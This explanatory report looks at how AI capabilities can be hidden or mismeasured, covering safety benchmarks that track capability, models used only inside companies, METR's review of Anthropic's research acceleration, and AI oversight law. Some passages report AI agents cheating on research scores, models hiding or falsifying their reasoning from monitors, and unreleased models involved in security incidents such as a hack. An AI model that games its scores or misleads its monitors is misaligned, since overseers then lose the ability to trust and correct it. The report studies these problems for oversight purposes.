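| A | 30 | 40 | −1.5 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −1.0 | 48 | 45 |
| C | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 44 | 80 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 1.0 | 66 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 2.0 | 80 | 52 |

The misconceptions test puts the models in the same order as the capability score, except that B and C swap places. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, which gives a correlation of 90%. For refusals they add up to 18, which gives a correlation of 10%. A company that replaced model D with model E could announce a 14-point gain on a safety test, even though E mainly knows more and is worse at refusing harmful requests.

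### Which safety tests tracked capability

Ren and colleagues applied the method to 26 chat models. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results on the capability tests. The table gives some of the score's correlations with safety tests.

| Property and test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
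| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Fair decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Ethical conduct in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −49.9% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to general capability.

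The most important result for an overseer is that more capable models tended to score higher on TruthfulQA and also to contain more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A company could therefore truthfully report progress on several safety tests for a model that had become more dangerous.

Sometimes the problem is the scoring. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, on which lower is better. For yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A calibrated model that always gives 70% confidence scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and one that always gives 90% scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score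 had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

A better test can separate honesty from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put models under pressure to say something false, then asked them neutral questions to establish what they believed, which distinguishes lies from mistakes. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest (correlations of 87.3% and −59.9%).

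*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of more models (53, on 48 benchmarks), supports much of this. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour often correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other tests of the same property, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of refusing harmful requests, and of not refusing harmless ones, measured something distinct. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

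Desai and colleagues also found that models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, were closer to their rankings on a reasoning test than to their rankings on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may get this wrong because of prejudice or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new model.

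### What a correlation cannot settle

How closely a safety test correlates with general capability depends on which models the researchers include. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests for AI agents, including one in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Skill at recognising safe records correlated 85% with a test of general knowledge across their first nine models, but only 16% across 20 models.

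Small samples easily produce correlations by chance. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, their correlation typically differs from zero by about 1 ÷ √(n − 1), which is 35 percentage points for nine models and 20 for 26. The correlations of around 80% in *Safetywashing* are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but those near the 40% cut-off could easily fall on the other side of it with different models. Models from the same family also resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of models.

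Safety training can itself create a correlation between models' general capability and their safety scores. In a discussion of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post that summarises the *Safetywashing* study, a reader objected that newer models are more capable and have probably also had more safety training, which might be why their safety scores rise. A co-author of the study agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and do not establish a cause, but defended them as a practical starting point.

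Some safety properties also need capability. A model can't warn a patient about a dangerous combination of drugs without knowing how the drugs interact. In such cases the safety gain is real, even if a larger model would have brought it anyway. *Safetywashing* acknowledges this and recommends that safety researchers concentrate on problems that larger models alone will not solve.

A correlation between safety scores and general capability also doesn't show that a piece of research is harmful, because it compares finished models and can't reveal what a particular technique did. If researchers change one model's training and its TruthfulQA score rises, they need to test its general ability before and after the change to find out whether it rose too. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a test is useful either. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark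 Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known risks with preset prompts. Those benchmarks would probably miss an ability that nobody had anticipated.

### Misleading labels and bad faith

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for honest confusion as well as dishonesty. They describe three ways in which capability research acquires a safety label, and someone can do any of them while sincerely believing the label. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies choose results that make them look responsible, and researchers describe their work in terms that appeal to funders.

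BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes some questions whose answers are in the passage, as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Results on the comparison questions had a correlation of 76.8% with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure. *Safetywashing* calls this a mistake, which is a fair description in the absence of evidence about what the company's staff knew.

Biopreparat's managers, by contrast, knew that their public account of its work was false. To show similar bad faith at an AI company, an investigator would need evidence such as internal messages in which staff acknowledged that a score mostly reflected capability and decided to present it as a measure of safety anyway. Regulators who rely on a misleading score may make the same wrong decision whether the company was dishonest or mistaken, but publishing the score's correlation with capability would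 correct an honest mistake without anyone having to prove a motive.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Work that is accurately labelled as safety research can also demonstrate a more general skill. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to prompts designed to get round refusals. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents could see one another's findings before trying again.

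The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score),

combined across several tests by a geometric mean, so a method got nothing if it failed to improve any one of them. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, for all ten problems, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%.

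Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people was uneven. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods, mostly rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

The agents could probably do much of the same work on capability. They read papers, wrote training code and kept whatever raised a score, and none of these steps requires the score to measure safety. Chen and colleagues expect feedback to be easier to get for capability than for harder alignment problems. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They measured success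 by how close the strong model came to one trained on correct answers, so a better method meant a more capable model. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 97% of the gap for about $18,000.

The agents may be less effective at improving capability than alignment. Fixing an alignment failure may only require bringing out behaviour that a model can already produce. About three-quarters of the agents' methods trained the model on its own outputs, and in another experiment Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment score with only about 2,400 examples. Teaching a model a new skill may take far more data and computation, and a half-hour experiment on one chip reveals little about how to run a training project that lasts for weeks. The agents' skill is therefore most likely to transfer to fine-tuning and elicitation. Even that could matter,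 since Davidson and colleagues estimated that such techniques can improve a model as much as several times more training computation would.

The study's own capability check can't resolve the question because it was designed to catch methods that damaged a model, not to flag improvements. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, but no dangerous skill such as hacking, and it could miss a loss of about ten points. Following instructions got worse with all ten winning methods, though each drop was within the margin of error. Mathematics and general knowledge mostly stayed level or improved. A more direct experiment would have the same agents try to raise scores on a capability benchmark, with the same time and equipment, and compare their progress.

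## Models used only inside the companies that build them

AI companies use agents to build their next models and to make models safer, and those agents may run on a model that nobody outside the company can use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines *internal deployment* as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. A model may stay internal for a few weeks before its public release, or for as long as the company uses it. Outsiders who rely on the company's products and published scores see an earlier stage of its work and can't tell how much earlier.

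### Why the best model may stay inside

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and 15 weeks before the public could use a model of the same class. Such a delay leaves the public further behind when progress is faster. If models improve at twice their former rate, a 15-week delay has the same effect as a 30-week delay did before.

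Employees may also use a model in ways that customers can't. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and internal systems that can read a company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Staff can also use more computation on each task. In AISI's hacking tests, models given more computation showed abilities that they hadn't shown with less. So employees may be able to do much more with a model than customers can, even when both use the same weights.

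Some reasons for keeping a model internal are unrelated to safety. Stix and colleagues point out that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has, so a model that can do part of their job may be worth more to the company if it is used internally than if it is sold. A leading company could use such a model to extend its lead, which would give it a reason to offer less access to its best work. In 2025, Stix and colleagues thought companies would probably use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems were in service.

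### What unreleased models did in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. The news site Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. The following month an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm*, on the news site Axios, that the mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

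Outsiders can assess mathematical results relatively easily, because a trained reader can check a proof without using the model that found it. But the companies decided which results to publish and when. The manuscripts prove that OpenAI had a model with exceptional mathematical ability, but we can learn almost nothing from them about the model's skill at hacking or biology. A company with equally strong results in those fields would have good reasons not to publish them.

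### Employees' doubts about release

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models, which are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these people think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They also described advanced models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

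OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to do more security work. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that the debate is taking place.

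Readers can't tell how many of the sources had worked with the models and how many were repeating what colleagues had told them. Two dozen people are also a small share of two companies with thousands of employees, and worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But people who could lose their jobs have an obvious reason to ask for anonymity. As with Alibek's account of Biopreparat, it makes sense to judge each claim separately. This many sources are good evidence that employees are arguing about release, but weaker evidence that nobody can make the models safe, a technical question on which the sources disagree.

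Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for several serious security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The hack also involved OpenAI, and METR, the American testing organisation, has published a brief independent investigation of how the AI agents behaved in it. Because the model was unreleased, Hugging Face's staff could not have bought it, tested it or read about it in a system card.

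### The feedback loop

When a company uses AI to do AI research, each model can help to build the next. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages:

1. A better model does more research work.
2. That work adds to the company's total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
3. The extra effort produces a better model.

Whether the loop fades or grows depends on the combined strength of the stages. As a simple illustration, suppose one improvement speeds up research enough to bring a second improvement g times as large, which brings a third, and so on. The total gain is

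1 + g + g² + g³ + …

If g is 0.5, the sum approaches 2, so each round adds less and the total gain approaches twice the original. If g is 1 or more, the gains continue until something stops them, such as a shortage of computing power. Researchers call this second case an *intelligence explosion*. The company does not have to release anything during the loop, so it could complete several rounds while its public products stayed the same.

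### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its records between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and a review of data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not try the unreleased models.

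METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the assessors would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. They based it partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, this score rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

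METR's staff confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the speed-up. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. One Anthropic researcher told them that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

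The result depended on scores for unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop), Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That argument no longer works once the internal models are included. An outsider could therefore have followed every published score and still missed the acceleration.

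Anthropic also disclosed less in public than in private. The public version of its August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement accurately reflected Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

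That line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

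### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling overall progress would require researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In her account, a model's ability depends on the computation used to train it and on how efficiently the company's methods use that computation, and researchers mainly improve the methods. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

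Suppose each source provides half of a year's progress, or 0.5 units out of 1. To reach 2 units while computation still provides 0.5, better methods must provide 1.5, three times as much as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model that gives labour and experiments equal weight,

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power stays the same, tripling the output takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that starting such an acceleration takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Sustaining it takes more, because researchers use up the easier discoveries sooner, so she suggests that about 10 times may be necessary today. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times.

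The agreement between these two numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and the staff voted with emoji reactions in a chat program. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and how it framed the questions. People who feel twelve times faster may also be counting only the part of their work that AI does well.

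### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In November 2026 it used METR's findings to estimate how much AI alone had sped up progress at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a figure of 1.7 times the historical rate. This is consistent with a simple calculation. If total progress doubles and AI is responsible for 80% of that change on a multiplicative scale, its contribution is

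2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

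Lifland and colleagues extrapolated in several ways. Projecting the staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028, and projecting the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 if they keep only the simulated histories that match the 1.7 figure. When they also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moves later, because fewer of the remaining histories show such rapid growth. Most of these methods start from Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so they support one another less than methods based on separate evidence would. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report influenced them most, call their analysis of why the old model failed highly preliminary, and warn that they wrote their post in haste and it may contain modelling errors.

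### A sceptical reading

Even if all of METR's published numbers are right, progress may not have doubled. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is just catching up. Brinsa adds that Anthropic had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which would also make its later progress look faster.

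The statistical interval also understates the real uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI's share of the speed-up stays at 80%, the same calculation as before gives an AI contribution of about 1.3 for the all-developer figure of 1.4, and about 1.2 and 2.4 for METR's outer values of 1.3 and 3. A forecaster who starts from 1.2 has much less reason to expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027.

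Davidson accepts that progress has sped up and now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he previously thought, but he is less sure what happens next. A doubling without more computing power rules out the strongest claims that experiments would limit progress, though a shortage of computing power could still limit it later, once AI has made labour plentiful. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

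Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since a rival could use an explanation of why research had sped up. But readers still have to rely on the judgement of METR's team, which was not unanimous and found much of the redacted evidence open to several interpretations.

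There is some reason to trust the assessors. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR depends on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it. On the published evidence, it is reasonable to believe that AI has noticeably sped up Anthropic's research, but the exact multiple and any date forecasters derive from it deserve much less confidence.

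### Legal duties before and after release

Product laws usually start to apply when a company puts something on sale. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent, although they found that most of the more than 20 legal texts they examined could be read as covering more than public release. California and New York have since passed laws that explicitly mention internal use. The table lists the main duties in those laws and in the European Union's.

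| Law | Duties that can apply before release | Duties at release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Notify the European Commission of very large models; assess risks throughout development; report serious incidents | Detailed report on the model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use; send the state summaries of internal risks; report critical incidents within 15 days | Public transparency report |
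| New York's RAISE Act | Register with the state; publish a similar framework and send similar summaries; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Public transparency report |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so its duties did not apply to the incidents of 2026. The main duties in both laws apply only to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company can therefore be covered before it has finished the model.

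In both states, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a limited release to selected partners counts but use by the company's own staff does not. The separate duties on internal use are meant to fill that gap. For example, a company must review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally.

### The European research exemption

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a model and a system, which is a model with the software that makes it usable. A company can put a system into service "for own use", which suggests that the Act covers internal deployment of systems. But its rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing them on the market. Kwon and Casper argue that these rules can also apply to models used internally, based on Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes before the Act's articles. Under that recital, a model counts as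 placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

The same recital excuses models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. But it says models with "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. This supports reading the law as covering the leading companies' internal models. However, a recital only guides the interpretation of a law, and no court has yet ruled on this reading.

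Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, argues that this exemption is narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research towards a product. The exemption would probably cover a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave so that they can study it, but probably not a model that writes code for the next commercial model.

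Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper interpret this exclusion as ending when a company starts using the system internally. That interpretation fits a coding assistant that the whole company relies on, but it is less clear how it applies to a model that causes damage during a test, since the company could argue that the model was still in development. Pistillo interprets the Act as covering systems that companies use in the EU or whose outputs they use there, which might leave out a model used only inside a Californian office.

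### Gaps that remain

The new laws have not fixed some of the weaknesses that researchers identified in 2025 and early 2026. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state defines "extensively", so a company largely decides when experiments become regulated use. Use of a model may spread from a few researchers to most of the staff without anyone making a decision that looks like deployment.

Periodic reporting can also miss changes that build up between assessments. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, though the company could have judged each change too small to report. They treat the Californian summaries as quarterly, but SB 53 also lets a company choose another reasonable schedule. Even under a strict quarterly rule, if the pace of progress has doubled,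 as much would change between reports as used to change in six months. The European code calls for companies to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, which suits continuous development better, but the companies decide which changes are material.

Officials also have few ways to check what they receive. Both state laws call for summaries, not the underlying test results. Anthropic's August report shows the difference, because only readers of the private version knew how close the company was to its threshold. In Europe, according to Kwon and Casper, regulators would mainly see a high-level safety framework for a model that stays inside a company, because the code requires the detailed report only when the model goes on the market. The Commission can ask for more, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models, but it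 has to know which model to ask about.

In April 2025, Clymer, Duan and colleagues wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the British and American testing institutes had no way to track models in internal use. They proposed that companies quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research, and suggested continuous testing of internal models. California's summaries partly meet the first proposal, but they go to a state emergency office. Neither state requires continuous testing of internal models.

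Officials receive incident reports sooner, but only for certain kinds of incident. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as critical only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls can also count if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An attack that damaged only another company's computers might not fall into either category. The European code is broader here because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the company never releases the model.

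The remaining option is to rely on employees. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents when they raise concerns with managers or the authorities, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. It does not protect people who talk to journalists, as the Axios sources did. New York's law has no equivalent provisions. Kwon and Casper add that such protections work only if someone inside recognises the problem and is willing to risk their career over it.

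## What the cases share and where they differ

Employees who speak up can reveal a model that their company keeps secret, but in several of the other cases insiders would have had nothing to report. The table compares all eight cases on the same four questions. Iraq has two rows because inspectors missed a programme before 1991 and found no revived programme in 2003.

| Case | What was declared | What was measured | What was there | What exposed it |
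|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Civilian biotechnology | Output of medicines; nothing inside the institutes | A large biological weapons programme | Defectors, then visits and an official admission |
| Iraq before 1991 | Peaceful nuclear research | Declared nuclear material | Secret enrichment and work on a bomb | Defeat in war, unrestricted inspections, a defector |
| Iraq in 2003 | No nuclear weapons programme | Sites, purchases and documents | No revived programme; some hidden papers and parts | The inspections, confirmed after the invasion |
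| Drug-discovery model | A search for safe medicines | Predicted benefits and toxicity | An ability to propose known warfare agents | A conference invitation and a reversed score |
| Networks with flat scores | Training on a puzzle | Accuracy and loss | Steady progress inside the network | Measurements of the weights |
| Weakly tested models | Ability at the level of the test score | Performance with fixed prompts and token limits | More ability than the score suggested | Fine-tuning and larger token limits |
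| Claude Mythos Preview | A general-purpose model, not explicitly trained to hack | General benchmarks and hacking tests, some of them saturated | Reliable exploit-writing | Anthropic's exploit tests, then harder public ones |
| Safety research | Safer models | Safety benchmarks | General capability behind many of the gains | Comparing rankings across many models |
| Models in internal use | Public products and brief summaries | Scores of public models | Stronger models and faster progress | Company announcements, employees and METR's review |

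Most of the measurements were accurate. Inspectors at Tuwaitha counted the fuel correctly, Biopreparat did make medicines, and the networks on the plateau did score about 50%. Outsiders went wrong when they used this information to draw conclusions about something nobody had measured. Checking the published numbers more carefully would have helped in few of these cases.

### Who knew about the capability

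In the Soviet Union, and in Iraq before 1991, some people knew about the weapons work and hid it. Overseers in such cases need access to those people and their records. They need the same kind of access when a company uses an AI model only internally, although the company may have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping the model to itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, accepts that states may struggle to detect secret AI projects even with their own intelligence services, so it relies partly on whistleblowers, who may themselves be worried about the danger.

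Nobody at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals knew that its software had a dangerous capability until someone asked a new question about it. A scientist there who went to the authorities in 2020 could only have described a search for safe medicines. The same is true of safety benchmarks when researchers are sincerely confused about what they measure.

Testers who stop a model at 2.5 million tokens may have the right model and the right question but allow too few tokens, in which case they need better elicitation. But testers can only test models they have access to, so AISI's larger token limits can't reveal anything about a model that a company has never mentioned.

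Some cases need more than one remedy. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill was at least partly a by-product, and saturated tests then made the model look no more capable than weaker ones. At Anthropic, METR needed access to staff and records, but interviews alone could not settle why progress had sped up, because the staff disagreed.

An overseer who has found nothing can start by comparing what insiders say in private with what the programme says in public. If the accounts conflict, someone may be hiding something. If they agree, there may be no dangerous capability, or one that nobody inside has noticed. More interviews will do little to show which is true, so the overseer should test instead.

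### Traces that do not depend on the stated goal

A trace is useful if it would be unlikely to appear when the stated goal is the whole truth. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × (chance of the trace with a hidden capability ÷ chance of the trace without one).

As an invented example, suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret weapons programme at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If 90% of weapons laboratories and 60% of civilian ones have test chambers, finding a chamber multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the estimate only to 14%. If 90% of secret enrichment plants and 1% of ordinary factories have an oversized power supply, finding one multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the estimate from 10% to 91%.

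This is why the electricity supply at Tarmiya was better evidence than Biopreparat's test chambers, for which the institutes could claim a civilian use.

Physical traces are less helpful with AI companies because their stated goals are broad. A company that says it is building general-purpose AI has an obvious reason to own a huge data centre, whether or not its next model will be good at hacking. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls training computation a "warning indicator, not capability itself".

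Research records may reveal more. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. A company's experiment logs could show which abilities it was trying to improve, much as the captured Iraqi progress report described work on a bomb. But they would not record a by-product that nobody had noticed.

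A network's weights don't depend on what its developer says it is for, but someone still has to interpret them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards. Methods for interpreting a network's internal workings don't yet provide evidence that all AI experts would accept as conclusive. Testing the finished model for a specified harm avoids much of this problem, because the tester doesn't need to know the stated goal or how the network works.

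### How far the weapons comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are as different as critics often say, for instance by showing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one applies well to AI, but nuclear inspection methods apply less well, for reasons involving intent, copying, physical size and legal access.

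Soviet and Iraqi officials wanted weapons, but most AI developers want a useful product, so proving bad intent would be the wrong test for a dangerous model. Developers without bad intent may also be more cooperative. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and Anthropic both published evidence of what their models could do, which neither government would have done. But Scher also considers secret state projects and rogue researchers, and a secret state project would resemble the weapons cases much more closely.

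The most damaging difference is how quickly a model can be copied. A country has to enrich more uranium for each additional bomb, but anyone with access to a model's weights can duplicate them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could copy in under half an hour. The IAEA could destroy the Iraqi equipment it found, but an inspector who deleted a model could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Daley argues that if overseers detect a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the model, the detection informs them but comes too late to serve as a warning.

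Timing makes the problem worse for AI. Inspectors found Iraq's enrichment plants before Iraq had a bomb, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) observes that an AI system has to be built before it can be tested for dangerous capabilities. Tests on earlier versions can provide some warning, but the sparse parity experiments are a reason not to rely on a low early score.

Large data centres do have a visible footprint. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure their size in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia:

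| Size in H100 equivalents | Approximate power use | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A facility that fits in a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that overseers could still find most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody tried to hide them, but would do much worse with smaller ones. That threshold comes from a single study of satellite images. Its classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that.

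Deliberate concealment would make the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than putting it underwater or in a mine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power needs of a site with 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. It adds that a government might generate substantial power in secret, since some military ships carry reactors of about that scale.

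Much AI research needs far less equipment. Scher cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100 equivalents to work out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Testing whether a method works at full scale often takes much more hardware, so a secret project might become visible only in its later stages.

AI oversight has one physical advantage over nuclear oversight. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that far fewer suppliers make advanced chips than handle uranium, which could make chips easier to track from the factory. Of 20.2 million existing chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, Koopmanschap and Barten report. They expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal what the owner is using it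 for.

Legal access could also be easier, because a government can order a company on its own territory to hand over records, whereas the IAEA could not force North Korea to admit its inspectors. But the American state laws currently require mainly summaries, and METR had access to Anthropic by invitation. A strong legal right to inspect may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections at any site in a member country, with no right of refusal, but Scher reports that no country has ever requested one.

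### Programmes missing from the list

The eight cases can show how a dangerous capability may stay hidden, but they are a poor sample for judging how often this happens. They would not include a perfectly concealed programme, or the thousands of harmless programmes that nobody had a reason to write about.

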